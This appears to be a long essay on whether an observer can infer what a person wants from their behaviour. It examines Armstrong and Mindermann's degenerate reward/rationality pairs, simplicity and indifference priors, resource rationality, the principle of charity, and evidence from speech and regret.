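The length depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. This limit may be thousands of bits, but it is the same whatever is being described. In ordinary science, the choice of language matters little in the long run. If a change of language shifts the odds against the true theory by 1,000 bits, a thousand observations that are each twice as probable under that theory shift them back. But compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so no record of behaviour can reverse the effect of the language on their relative odds.

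### How close the degenerate pairs come to the simplest

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a short recipe converts any compatible pair into a degenerate one. They build the recipes from six basic operations:

1. Apply a rationality model to a reward function, which gives a policy.
2. Turn a policy into the indifferent model for that policy.
3. Turn a policy into the reward for following it.
4. Combine a rationality model with the zero reward.
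5. Combine a reward function with the greedy model.
6. Negate both members of a pair.

Operations 1, 2 and 4, in that order, produce the indifferent pair, in which the person wants nothing. Operations 1, 3 and 5 produce the greedy pair, in which the person wants only to follow the policy, and operation 6 then turns it into the anti-greedy pair. All six operations are short in ordinary programming languages. For example, the greedy model needs little more than a loop over the available actions that keeps the best one found so far.

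A language is *c-reasonable* if neither operation 6 alone nor any of these three recipes ever adds more than $c$ bits to the length of a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Proposition 7) that in such a language the three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest pair that fits the policy. They apply the recipes to that simplest pair, whatever it is. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and $c$ is 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050 bits.

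The proof is correct, though it depends mostly on the definition of a reasonable language. The result is also weaker than it may sound, because a gap of 50 bits is tiny next to a million but corresponds to a factor of $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, in prior probability. Proposition 7 could hold even if the *sensible pair*, the one that most people would accept, were the simplest and that much more probable than each degenerate pair. A NeurIPS referee made a related complaint about the conference version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The constant in that version has to satisfy several inequalities at once and could be large, so the referee asked for an upper bound to make the results more meaningful.

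Proposition 8 states that, in a $c$-reasonable language, negating both members of a pair changes its length by at most $c$ bits. The bound holds in either direction because a second negation restores the original pair. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes the two pairs as differing by two minus signs. The bound applies to the sensible pair as well as the degenerate ones, however complex the sensible pair is.

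Both propositions concern Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general. In practice, machine-learning methods favour simplicity through *regularisation*, for example by penalising large weights in a network. Shah, who introduced the post in a series on value learning, notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to these methods, but he takes it as a sign that they would fail too.

### Whether the sensible pair is more complex

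A simplicity prior favours a degenerate pair only if the sensible pair is clearly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is but don't prove it. In their Conjecture 9, they propose that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair is not close to the simplest pair that fits the policy. They leave "reasonable pair" informal because a formal definition would probably solve the problem of inferring values.

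Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this influence is for a particular person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, not merely that irrelevant numbers influence people. In effect, it contains a record of how far the person falls short of their own wishes in every situation. The degenerate pairs have trivial records, because the indifferent and greedy pairs never show a shortfall and the anti-greedy pair shows the same shortfall at every step.

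Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements about bias vary, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine which behaviour is biased. They also point out that philosophers, economists and others have long looked for a simple method of inferring values from behaviour and haven't found one.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* condenses the case into the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. We can write this more exactly. Let $B$ be the record of biases. A short program can compute both the policy $\pi$ and the record $B$ from the sensible pair $(p,R)$, so apart from a small constant

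$$K_L(p,R)\;\ge\;K_L(\pi,B)$$

The indifferent and greedy pairs need only slightly more than $K_L(\pi)$ bits, so the sensible pair is longer than both if $B$ adds many bits to $\pi$.

The conference version makes this a formal condition. The shortest description of the policy and the record together must be longer than the shortest description of the policy alone by more than five times the constant. The referee called this a strong assumption without justification and suspected the authors had picked the number five to make the proof work. The authors' explanation persuaded the referee, who raised the paper's score. The dispute with Daniel Kokotajlo, described below, was largely about the same assumption.

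### Priors that count computing time

The greedy pair is short to write down but wasteful to run. To find the best action it calculates the reward of each one, and each calculation requires running the whole policy to see whether it would choose that action. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity that penalise this. If $\ell$ is the total length of the programs for the model and the reward, and $t$ is their running time together, the measures are the smallest possible values of

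$$\ell+\log t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell+t$$

Suppose there are 16 possible actions and one run of the policy takes a million steps. The greedy pair then takes about 16 million steps. With base-2 logarithms, the first measure adds 4 bits for the extra time. The second adds about 15 million, which would make the greedy pair far less probable than a pair of similar length that ran as fast as the policy.

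The second measure doesn't exclude the indifferent pair. The indifferent model doesn't use its reward, so running it takes about as long as running the policy. For the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest letting the rationality model read the program that calculates the reward. If that program has the form "run this policy and reward whatever it picks", a modified greedy model can detect this and run the policy once. It still returns the same policy as the ordinary greedy model for every reward. They only sketch the proof, and the shortcut assumes that models can read programs. Even without the shortcut, though, a prior that counts computing time wouldn't exclude the indifferent pair.

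Other fixes have similar problems. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the model's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the model and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann respond that a mixture could still meet the requirement. Alice could be indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest, which would split the description of her policy between the model and the reward.

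In a discussion of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, one reader suggested requiring a simple reward and a model that pursues it effectively, but then noticed that this tends to pick out goals that are useful for almost anything, or crude ones such as maximising entropy. A second reader proposed checking candidate rewards against obvious facts. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he argued that any reward that ranked the stabbing higher must be wrong. Armstrong replied that ruling out a particular reward is easy, but that very many others are simpler than the sensible one, and ruling them all out would in effect mean writing the sensible reward by hand. The second reader objected that his test excludes whole classes of rewards at once, which seems right. But the test works because we already know that people don't want to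 stab themselves, and a preference for short descriptions doesn't include that knowledge.

### Kokotajlo's analogy with physics

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this reasoning would prove too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws that determine what follows from them. The history also has degenerate explanations. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws could specify the exact history, or the initial conditions could contain the whole history and the laws could do nothing. Both explanations can be built from the shortest description of the history, so both are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation.

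The choice matters for questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the laws make the actual history happen whatever the initial conditions, posting the codes would have changed nothing. Most philosophers of science would still not conclude that we cannot find the laws of physics by preferring simplicity. Kokotajlo thinks they should be equally unimpressed by the argument about human values.

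Armstrong replied that the two tasks are different. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything, including what would happen in circumstances that never arise. That is what physicists want, so there would be nothing left to do. Someone with the same advantages who knew Alice's whole policy would still have to decide what she wants. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions in order to say what would have happened under other conditions. Another participant doubted this, because a good enough predictor could take a record in which the launch codes appear online and predict what follows.

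A participant raised a better objection to the analogy, which is that the same laws act at every moment. The state of the world at noon leads to its state a second later, which leads to the next, so a single history contains an enormous number of inputs and outputs for the same laws. Alice's rationality model takes a reward as input and produces a policy, but an observer sees only her policy for one reward and doesn't see the reward. To learn her model the way physicists learn laws, we would need to know many different rewards and her policy under each. Shah and colleagues could give their network this data because they had programmed the demonstrators.

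Proposition 7 is not enough to establish that simplicity will fail to find human values, because a similar result holds for physics, where simplicity seems to work. But the analogy with physics doesn't show that simplicity will succeed.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Kokotajlo argues more directly that Armstrong and Mindermann never refute what he calls the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, the idea that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is consistent with this hypothesis. Each degenerate pair contains a description of the policy, so if the shortest such description uses the sensible pair, a degenerate pair must contain that pair plus something extra. A search that tried shorter descriptions first would then reach the sensible pair before the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis himself and claims only that the paper gives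 little reason to reject it.

He also thinks the arguments for Conjecture 9 fail to support it. A sensible pair may be enormously complex and still be the simplest available, because the policy comes from a messy brain in a varied world. The pair may contain information that the policy lacks, but so does any particular way of generating a policy. And the long failure to find a simple method is no stronger as evidence than physicists' failure so far to complete physics.

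Armstrong defended the argument from information with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and another into the same picture and a second, complicated picture. If the complicated picture is even partly independent of the shared one, the second file must be larger when both files are compressed as far as possible. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the complicated one for the record of biases.

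Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question. If the hypothesis is true, the sensible pair is about as long as the shortest description of the policy. The record of biases then adds almost no length to that description, and the second picture isn't independent of the first. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, but thought someone would have to produce it. He took the fact that nobody had as evidence against it.

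Kokotajlo is right about the logic, since the comparison assumes the independence that the hypothesis denies. Armstrong's appeal to past failure is also weaker than it looks, because we would expect psychology and economics to lack a simple way to derive the biases whether or not the hypothesis is true. If it is true, a simple way exists, which is to find the shortest pair that generates the policy and extract the biases from it. This instruction is easy to write, but no program can carry it out for every policy, and nobody has a complete human policy to try it on.

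But nothing in the exchange makes the hypothesis likely. One participant argued that if many pairs are about as complex as the correct one, the correct one would be the simplest only by luck. Kokotajlo objected that similar complexity isn't equal complexity. A theory with a pointless twist added is slightly longer than the original, so it can't be the simplest. This answers the worry about twists added to the sensible pair, but it doesn't cover descriptions of behaviour that never use a reward, and the same participant would be astonished if a reward inside people's heads drove what they do.

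Kokotajlo has a similar doubt. He expects better theories of the mind to describe many components without automatically dividing them into a reward and a rationality model. People would then have to debate which components a helpful AI should respect and which it should improve on. He is also wary of measuring simplicity by description length alone. A short program could produce someone's policy by simulating a universe with simple laws, whose inhabitants write out the policy in giant letters, and then reading the letters. He therefore prefers a prior that counts computing time, under which the sensible pair might again come first.

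Simplicity sometimes seems to reveal what a person wants. For example, someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. We could accept the claim and add a separate excuse for each fact, or we could suppose that the person mainly wants others to think they care. Many people would accept the shorter explanation. But both explanations already assume that the person pursues their goals more or less competently. Simplicity may well help to choose between two ordinary explanations after something else has excluded the degenerate ones.

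If the hypothesis is true, however, the propositions still hold, but a simplicity prior no longer prefers a degenerate pair to the sensible one. The sensible pair's probability then depends on how many rivals there are and how much longer they are. If the rivals are a hundred other compatible pairs, each 8 bits longer, then each has 1/256 of the sensible pair's probability. Together they have 100/256, or about 0.39 times as much, so the sensible pair has a probability of about 72 per cent.

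### The negated pair

The sensible pair would also have to be simpler than its own negative. Armstrong thinks Proposition 8 is sufficient here even if the rest of his argument fails. If the two pairs are about equally complex, simplicity can't tell us whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. Kokotajlo replied that this reasoning would make simplicity useless everywhere, because we can invert several parts of any theory so that the changes cancel, and get a theory of about the same length. Armstrong answered that simplicity does work in other fields, so this one must be different.

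A simplicity prior doesn't distinguish between models that differ only by inversions that cancel out. This is harmless in physics. Physicists call the electron's charge negative and the proton's positive, but they could swap the signs everywhere and predict the same experimental results, so nothing anyone does depends on the convention. A system that acts on a person's reward does depend on the sign. If it gets the sign wrong, it pursues what the person least wants, which is potentially disastrous.

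Kokotajlo could still say that the version without the inversions is slightly shorter, and that this is enough. A minus sign might add 8 bits, which would favour the shorter pair by 256 to one. This gives the right answer for someone who likes watching thrillers, because the sensible pair is "choose the action with the most thrillers", and its negative needs an extra minus sign in front of the thrillers.

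But the prior can favour the negated pair when someone only wants to avoid pain. The sensible pair is "choose the highest value of minus pain". The negated pair is "choose the lowest value of pain", which describes a person who loves pain and always acts against that wish. If "highest" and "lowest" take equally long to write, the negated pair is shorter, and the prior favours it by 256 to one. A language with a built-in word for comfort, defined as minus pain, would reverse the result. In both examples, the small gap in length comes from which quantities the language treats as positive. The gap has no evident connection with what the person wants, so it can't justify choosing between a reward and its opposite.

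### The choice of language

A language can also explicitly favour the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one that encodes the sensible pair as the single digit 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long code. A simplicity prior based on that language would select the sensible pair immediately, but anyone who wrote the language would need to know the sensible pair already. The language isn't reasonable by their definition, since converting its shortest pair into a degenerate one adds a huge number of bits. But the definition depends on a limit on $c$, which they set at whatever seems intuitively low enough.

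Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose that in some language the sensible account of Alice takes 1,000 bits and the greedy account takes 980. The prior favours the greedy account by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. A programmer then adds a ready-made procrastination routine for convenience, because many people procrastinate. This might shorten the sensible account to 960 bits and leave the greedy one at 980. The prior now favours the sensible account by about a million to one, although nobody has learned anything new about Alice. Both languages are general-purpose, and in both the gap between the two accounts is only 20 bits, so a limit on $c$ of 50 bits, for example, would not exclude either language.

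Human intuition about simplicity has the same difficulty. Armstrong argues that dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes seems simple to people because they can't switch off their ability to understand other minds. That ability works like a large library of ready-made routines, and nobody has written it out as a program. When people find it simpler to say that Alice procrastinates than that she wants to follow her policy, they are measuring length in a language that already includes the library. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests giving an AI part of this library. If the system understood human concepts well enough, its designers could tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the reply was that it wouldn't, but it would come much closer than other approaches and might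 be refined.

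## Indifference, resource limits and charity as sources of a prior

A simplicity prior's ranking of compatible pairs depends partly on the language used to describe them, which is a reason to consider other sources for a prior. An observer could assign all hypotheses equal probability, work out which mistakes a brain with limited time and memory ought to make, or require any interpretation to make the person largely reasonable.

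### Treating all hypotheses alike

Under the *principle of indifference*, an observer with no reason to favour any hypothesis gives them all the same probability. If the observer applies this to every possible rationality model, they can't learn what someone wants from their behaviour. For example, suppose Alice faces two situations with two actions in each, so she has four possible policies, and that she has one of three possible rewards. A rationality model assigns a policy to each reward, so there are $4^3=64$ models. For each reward, 16 of the 64 models assign it the policy she follows. Her policy therefore has a likelihood of 1/4 under every reward, and observing it doesn't change the rewards' relative odds. The same counting works for any finite number of rewards and policies.

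With a smaller family of models, the observer has to decide what to spread the probability evenly over. Suppose Alice follows a Boltzmann model when choosing between two options whose values differ by 1. If the observer spreads probability evenly over values of the constant in the model from 0 to 10, the chance that she picks the better option more than 90 per cent of the time is 78 per cent. If the observer spreads it evenly over the rate at which she picks the better option, from 50 to 100 per cent, that chance is 20 per cent. The constant and the rate are two ways of labelling the same models, and the principle of indifference gives no reason to prefer either.

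Rewards raise the same difficulty. A common prior in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this prior favours some policies over others. In an example with the same structure as theirs, Alice lives in a village with one way to spend an evening and can move permanently to a town with two. She chooses optimally and plans so far ahead that only the long run matters.

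| Alice's policy | When it is optimal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, but choose the cinema if in town | Village best, cinema second | 1/6 |
| Stay, but choose the theatre if in town | Village best, theatre second | 1/6 |
| Move and go to the cinema | Cinema best | 1/3 |
| Move and go to the theatre | Theatre best | 1/3 |

An observer who claims to have no opinion about what Alice likes therefore gives two-to-one odds that she will move, only because the town offers more activities. Indifference between the four policies, with a probability of 1/4 each, would require a different prior over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that, for an optimal agent, the bias disappears on average over all possible environments, but it remains in Alice's environment.

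### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli construct a prior that gives every deterministic policy the same weight. They describe a reward function by the long-run value of each situation and a penalty for each action the person doesn't take. The values are spread evenly on both sides of zero, and the penalties from zero to a fixed limit. They adjust the range of the values so that each policy is optimal for the same share of the reward functions.

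They then average all the reward functions in this set that fit the observed behaviour, and call the result the *reward centroid*. In this average, the long-run values cancel. The action the person takes has no penalty, and every other action has the same average penalty. After a change of units, the centroid gives 1 to whatever the person does in the situations they visit, and 0 to anything else they could have done there.

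This is the degenerate reward for following the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann paired with the greedy model. They gave it as an example of an absurd interpretation, but here it results from trying not to favour any policy. For a maximum-entropy agent, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability, and a reward of this form fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

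Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids in 10-by-10 grids. In one test, the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. The program then had to act in a grid where every arrow moved it the opposite way, and it repeated the expert's actions as far as possible. If the expert had pressed the right arrow to reach something on the right, pressing it again would have taken the program further from it.

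The prior is also unbiased only in the environment they built it for. In their counterexample, a person has two actions, neither of which moves her, and the prior is indifferent between them. In a new environment, the second action moves her permanently to another place. If we set the limits on rewards and penalties to 1, the same prior gives a probability of about 40 per cent that staying is optimal and 60 per cent that moving is. Half of the rewards in the set penalise the first action, which now keeps her where she is.

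Lazzati and Metelli use this distribution to find a compromise between trusting an arbitrary reward that fits and preparing for the worst one. This use is reasonable, and they don't claim that people's wants follow the distribution. But they assume that the observer already knows the rationality model. If the observer is also indifferent between Alice and the anti-rational Alice, the centroids for the two are exact opposites and average to zero for every action, so a program that maximised this average would rank all actions equally.

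### Jeffreys and maximum-entropy priors

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives the same answer however we label the hypotheses. It weights each parameter value by how sharply the data distinguish it from its neighbours. If $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures this, then

$$P(\theta)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$$

The Jeffreys prior gives the same answer whether we describe Alice by the constant or by the rate. If the two options differ in value by 1 and the constant is positive, it gives a 41 per cent chance that she picks the better option more than 90 per cent of the time.

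It breaks down when the difference in reward is unknown too. As before, Alice's choices between A and B depend only on the product of the constant $c$ and the difference $d$. If $q$ is the probability that she chooses A, the matrix is

$$I(c,d)=q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix} d^2 & cd\\ cd & c^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is $q^2(1-q)^2(c^2d^2-c^2d^2)=0$. The prior density is therefore zero for every pair of values, so no rescaling can make it add up to 1. A matrix like this one is *singular* (has a zero determinant) whenever some change in the parameters has no effect on the data. The observer could apply the Jeffreys rule to the product $cd$ alone, but would still need a conditional prior for how the product divides into a constant and a difference, which the rule doesn't provide.

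A *maximum-entropy prior* is the most evenly spread distribution that fits what the observer already knows. It is different from the maximum-entropy model of choice. If the observer knows only that the hypotheses are Alice and the anti-rational Alice, each gets probability one half. If a designer adds the requirement that people pursue their own rewards with probability 0.9, Alice gets 0.9 and the anti-rational Alice gets 0.1, but the designer supplied that figure. For continuous quantities, one must also decide what counts as evenly spread, which again means choosing between the constant and the rate.

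### Mistakes that save effort

On the theory of *resource rationality*, associated with the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. Many biases then follow from the cost of thinking. Let $H$ be the set of mental procedures available to someone. For a reward function $R$, the theory predicts that they use

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\big(\text{expected reward under } R \text{ from using } h-\text{cost of } h\big)$$

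Suppose someone has to estimate the price of a bottle of wine after seeing an irrelevant number, and their first guess is £16 too low. Each further moment of thought halves the remaining error, but takes effort that is as bad for them as £1.50 of error. They should stop after three moments, because a fourth would reduce the error by only £1. Their answer is then still £2 too low, biased towards the irrelevant number. If errors mattered ten times as much, they should stop after six moments, with an error of 25p.

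The theory can supply a prior over rationality models because it replaces an arbitrary function with a few unknowns, such as which procedures are available and what resources each one uses. An observer could estimate these in tasks with known goals and then use the estimates to interpret other behaviour. The theory also makes testable predictions, for example that the bias shrinks when more is at stake.

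Of the three degenerate pairs, resource rationality excludes the anti-greedy one, since finding the worst action takes as much effort as finding the best and earns less. It usually excludes the indifferent pair too. Someone who wants nothing gains nothing from effort, so they should do whatever is easiest, which probably isn't working hard just before a deadline. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because if Alice's only reward is for following her policy, following it is the best thing she can do, provided that working out what it requires takes little effort.

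Including the effort of thinking in the model also introduces a new ambiguity. Suppose Alice doesn't compare pension plans, although a better one would pay her £50 more a year. She may not care much about the money, or she may find the comparison exhausting. If she starts comparing plans once the gain reaches £200 a year, we learn that avoiding the effort matters about as much to her as that gain, but not how much either matters compared with anything else. This affects how to help her, because a program that compared the plans for her would be very useful if the effort put her off, but of little use if she didn't care about the money.

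Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory provide priors over human planning, by redefining many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They object that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they consider certainly false.

The second objection arises because a mental shortcut can only be optimal for some goal. If the shortcut evolved by natural selection, that goal was reproduction. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes how selection promoted reproduction indirectly, by making people find food, sex and caring for children rewarding. Petersen adds that this doesn't make reproduction people's one true goal, since what they find rewarding fits the goal of happiness or satisfaction with life at least as well. Contraception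 lets people enjoy sex without reproducing, so an observer who assumed that their choices were optimal for reproduction would have to treat using it as a mistake.

Defenders can answer that $R$ in the formula can be the person's own reward rather than evolution's goal, with evolution determining only which procedures are available and the resources they use. People may also adjust their shortcuts to their own goals during their lives, as someone who keeps missing trains learns to leave earlier. Petersen's account also helps defenders, because the rewards that selection gave people are among the things people pursue.

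This seems a good answer to the charge about evolution's goals. But if reproduction is no longer the standard, we need another reason to think that people's shortcuts serve their own goals well. The person who learns to leave earlier is evidence for this only if we already know they want to catch the train. A person who wanted to miss trains, and always acted against that wish, would also learn to leave earlier.

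### Radical interpretation

Philosophers of language considered a similar problem before anyone worked on inverse reinforcement learning. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances. If the sky is clear and the speaker accepts a sentence that seems to mean "it is raining", the sentence may mean something else, or the speaker may be mistaken. The interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together, just as Alice's observer has to work out her reward and her rationality model together.

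Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, a term that the philosopher N. L. Wilson had introduced in 1959 when discussing how names refer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which requires the interpreter to find the speaker's beliefs largely consistent, and correspondence, which requires finding them largely true of the speaker's surroundings. Davidson allowed for mistakes, but only against a background of beliefs that make sense.

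David Lewis applied charity to desires as well as beliefs. The task in *Radical interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) is to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, starting from the physical facts about him. Lewis's preferred method begins with Karl's behaviour and the evidence he has encountered during his life. The interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that would give Karl good reasons for what he does and that someone with his history could reasonably have, and only then works out what his words mean. Finding the beliefs and desires in this way is close to inverse reinforcement learning, with charity in place of the prior.

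Charity excludes the anti-greedy pair because, on that interpretation, Alice's desires always count against what she does, so they never make her behaviour reasonable. The indifferent pair also fails, because someone who wants nothing has no reason to do anything. The greedy pair passes this test, because a person who wants only to follow her policy has a reason to follow it. To exclude it, the interpreter needs Lewis's other requirement, that the desires themselves make sense for someone who has lived Alice's life.

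Lewis later added an appeal to *naturalness*. He held that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others are arbitrary combinations. Other things equal, he thought, an interpreter should prefer beliefs and desires about the more natural properties. Wanting to watch thrillers is then a better interpretation than wanting to watch thrillers until 2040 and comedies afterwards, even if both fit everything the person has done so far. The reward for following the policy does badly by this standard, because the rewarded actions have nothing in common except that Alice does them. If some properties really are more natural than others, that would also be a reason to prefer one language to another when defining a simplicity prior. But naturalness can't determine the sign of a reward, because wanting pain and wanting to avoid it concern the same property.

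Even together, these requirements may not yield a single interpretation. The philosopher McCarthy finds that Davidson's and Lewis's constraints allow many incompatible interpretations of even a simple language, if they allow any at all. He argues that a modest set of further principles can remove this indeterminacy, at least for an idealised agent.

It is also unclear how much irrationality charity permits. The usual account of Alice's nine days is that she wants the paper finished but puts it off, which makes eight of the days mistakes. If we counted only those nine days, charity would favour the view that she prefers to finish at the last moment. But an interpreter has to make sense of her whole life. If she made a thousand other decisions in the same period and nearly all were sensible, eight mistakes are a small exception. *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation* attributes a stricter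 view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats agents as perfectly rational or nearly so. It does not present him as an opponent of charity, but his version would leave much less room for procrastination.

### What kind of principle charity is

It is hard to see how anyone could have discovered from behaviour that people mostly act in line with their wants, as charity assumes. Evolution doesn't support the assumption either, because natural selection affects what animals do and so can't distinguish between two interpretations of the same behaviour. An animal that always avoided food would starve, but one that hated food and always acted against its wishes would eat as well as any other.

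Davidson thought instead that charity is a condition for interpreting anyone at all. The idea is plausible for wants, as Petersen's rough definition of valuing shows. In it, a system values a state if it processes its observations in a way designed to select actions that achieve that state. By this definition, whatever leads Alice to finish the paper is a desire to finish it. Calling it a dislike of finishing that she always acts against would misuse the word "dislike". The anti-rational Alice is then a misdescription of the ordinary one, so we don't need to give her a small probability.

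In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) revises his earlier view, saying that he had put the problem too individualistically because Karl is a member of a kind. If a state counts as a desire because of what it typically does in people, one unusual person could have the desire for tea and always avoid tea because of it. Charity would then allow an anti-rational individual, though it would still exclude an anti-rational species.

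The definition also often leaves open exactly what an agent wants. Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball as if it were a fly. The frog may have been after a fly, food in general or any small dark moving thing, and each account makes its behaviour reasonable. Petersen is sympathetic to Dennett's doubt that there is a definite answer, but he thinks the answer becomes more definite as an animal gains more ways of detecting its prey and adjusting its behaviour. A frog that moved elsewhere when it kept catching metal balls would more plausibly be after flies. This suggests that human wants are more definite than a frog's, but not that they are fully definite.

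When the definition of charity doesn't settle a question, charity looks more like a standard that belongs to the interpreter. The interpreter has to decide which desires are reasonable for a person with Alice's history and how many mistakes are too many, and people disagree about both. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

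Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, offers a way to reduce the interpreter's role. He defends a version of Wilson's principle that differs from Davidson's, and derives it from the connection between interpreting people and how they interpret themselves. If he is right, Alice's understanding of herself would help set the standard. An interpreter who found procrastination reasonable would still have to consider that she regards it as a failing. The interpreter would therefore need some way to find out how she sees herself, in addition to observing her choices about work and rest.

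The answer may therefore differ for different parts of the principle. The meaning of "want" seems to include the idea that people on the whole pursue what they want, but it does not imply that Alice's eight days of rest were a mistake.

### Agents and devices

Charity applies only to things that have wants, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to calculate the probability that something does. In the paper, a system is an *agent* if we describe it by the goal it pursues, and a *device* if we describe it directly by how it responds to inputs. A falling stone is a poor candidate for an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A network that plays the board game Go well is a better candidate, because "it wants to win" is a short description, while its internal numbers would take very long to list.

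Orseau and colleagues start with a probability of one half for each type of explanation, agent or device, and update it by Bayes' rule. They test the method on an object that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent pursues one of the balloons but makes wrong moves at an unknown rate. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it.

Suppose the object moves in a straight line to the red balloon in ten steps. An agent with that goal has a 1/11 probability of making these moves, averaged over all error rates. With four equally likely goals, the agent explanation therefore gives the moves a probability of about 1/44. The device explanation gives them a probability of 1/286 if the device faces the same conditions at every step. The probability that the object is an agent rises from 50 to about 87 per cent. The indifferent pair, in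 which Alice has a policy but no wants, resembles a device. This method compares how well the pair and the goals predict the behaviour, rather than excluding the pair in advance.

The comparison still depends on the priors within each type. Orseau and colleagues consider a version that penalises devices for computing time, and note that almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal, which would cut the prior weight of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to one in a trillion. This correction may be sensible, but they chose it because they already had a view about which systems should count as agents. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids, and that it measures how well a goal-based description fits, which may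 depend on the observer.

The method also doesn't require agents to be competent, because Orseau and colleagues give equal weight to all error rates from 0 to 100 per cent. This matters little in the grid. An agent that always errs has three wrong moves to choose from at each step, so it is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times less likely to produce a particular ten-step path than an agent that never errs. But Alice has only two actions, so after ten choices, a goal she served every time and a goal she thwarted every time both have a likelihood of 1/11. If the prior allowed only error rates below one half, the same ten choices would favour the goal she served by 2,047 to one.

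## Evidence from speech, regret and brain mechanisms

So far, Alice's observer has had to rely mainly on what she does, but people also say what they want and complain about their own mistakes. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument about simplicity, one participant imagined someone who says they would be exercising instead of watching TV if they were more rational, and someone who insists, "no really, my reward function is not empty". The participant argued that such remarks show how behaviour divides into wants and errors, and seem to rule out the degenerate pairs.

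Armstrong answered that a remark is a speech act, and the observer needs some way to know whether it is true. Alice's policy includes what she says, so the indifferent pair also predicts that she will say she wants things. The greedy pair predicts that she will complain about her own irrationality, because it rewards her for doing so. Her remark "my reward function is not empty" contradicts the indifferent pair only if it is true, and the same applies to her complaints and the greedy pair. To use her words against either pair, the observer has to assume some link between what she says and what she wants.

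### A sword or a phone

Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* works through one such link. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. After the sword they say "I'm happy with my gift", and after the phone they say they are unhappy with it. The observer considers only two rationality models, full rationality and full anti-rationality. The reward has four weights, any of which can be negative:

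- $\alpha$ is the value of getting the sword instead of the phone.
- $\beta$ is the value of saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- $\gamma$ is the extra value of saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- $\delta$ is the extra value of saying "happy" after getting the phone.

The words have no built-in meaning here, so a person may like saying "happy" for its own sake. After the sword, saying "happy" is worth $\beta+\gamma$ more than saying "unhappy", and after the phone it is worth $\beta+\delta$ more. A rational person who talks as this one does must therefore have $\beta+\gamma\ge0$ and $\beta+\delta\le0$. For an anti-rational person both signs are reversed. This gives

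$$\text{rational: }\gamma\ge-\beta\ge\delta\qquad\qquad\text{anti-rational: }\gamma\le-\beta\le\delta$$

Neither condition restricts $\alpha$, because the gift arrives by chance and nothing the person says affects it. Under either model, the person could want either gift.

Now suppose the observer assumes that expressions of regret are accurate. Since the person complains about the phone, $\alpha$ can't be negative. The table gives an example of each kind of pair, with $\beta$ set to 0.

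| Interpretation | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | Before the assumption | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants the sword and wants to be honest | 1 | 1 | −1 | possible | possible |
| Rational, wants the phone and wants to lie | −1 | 1 | −1 | possible | excluded |
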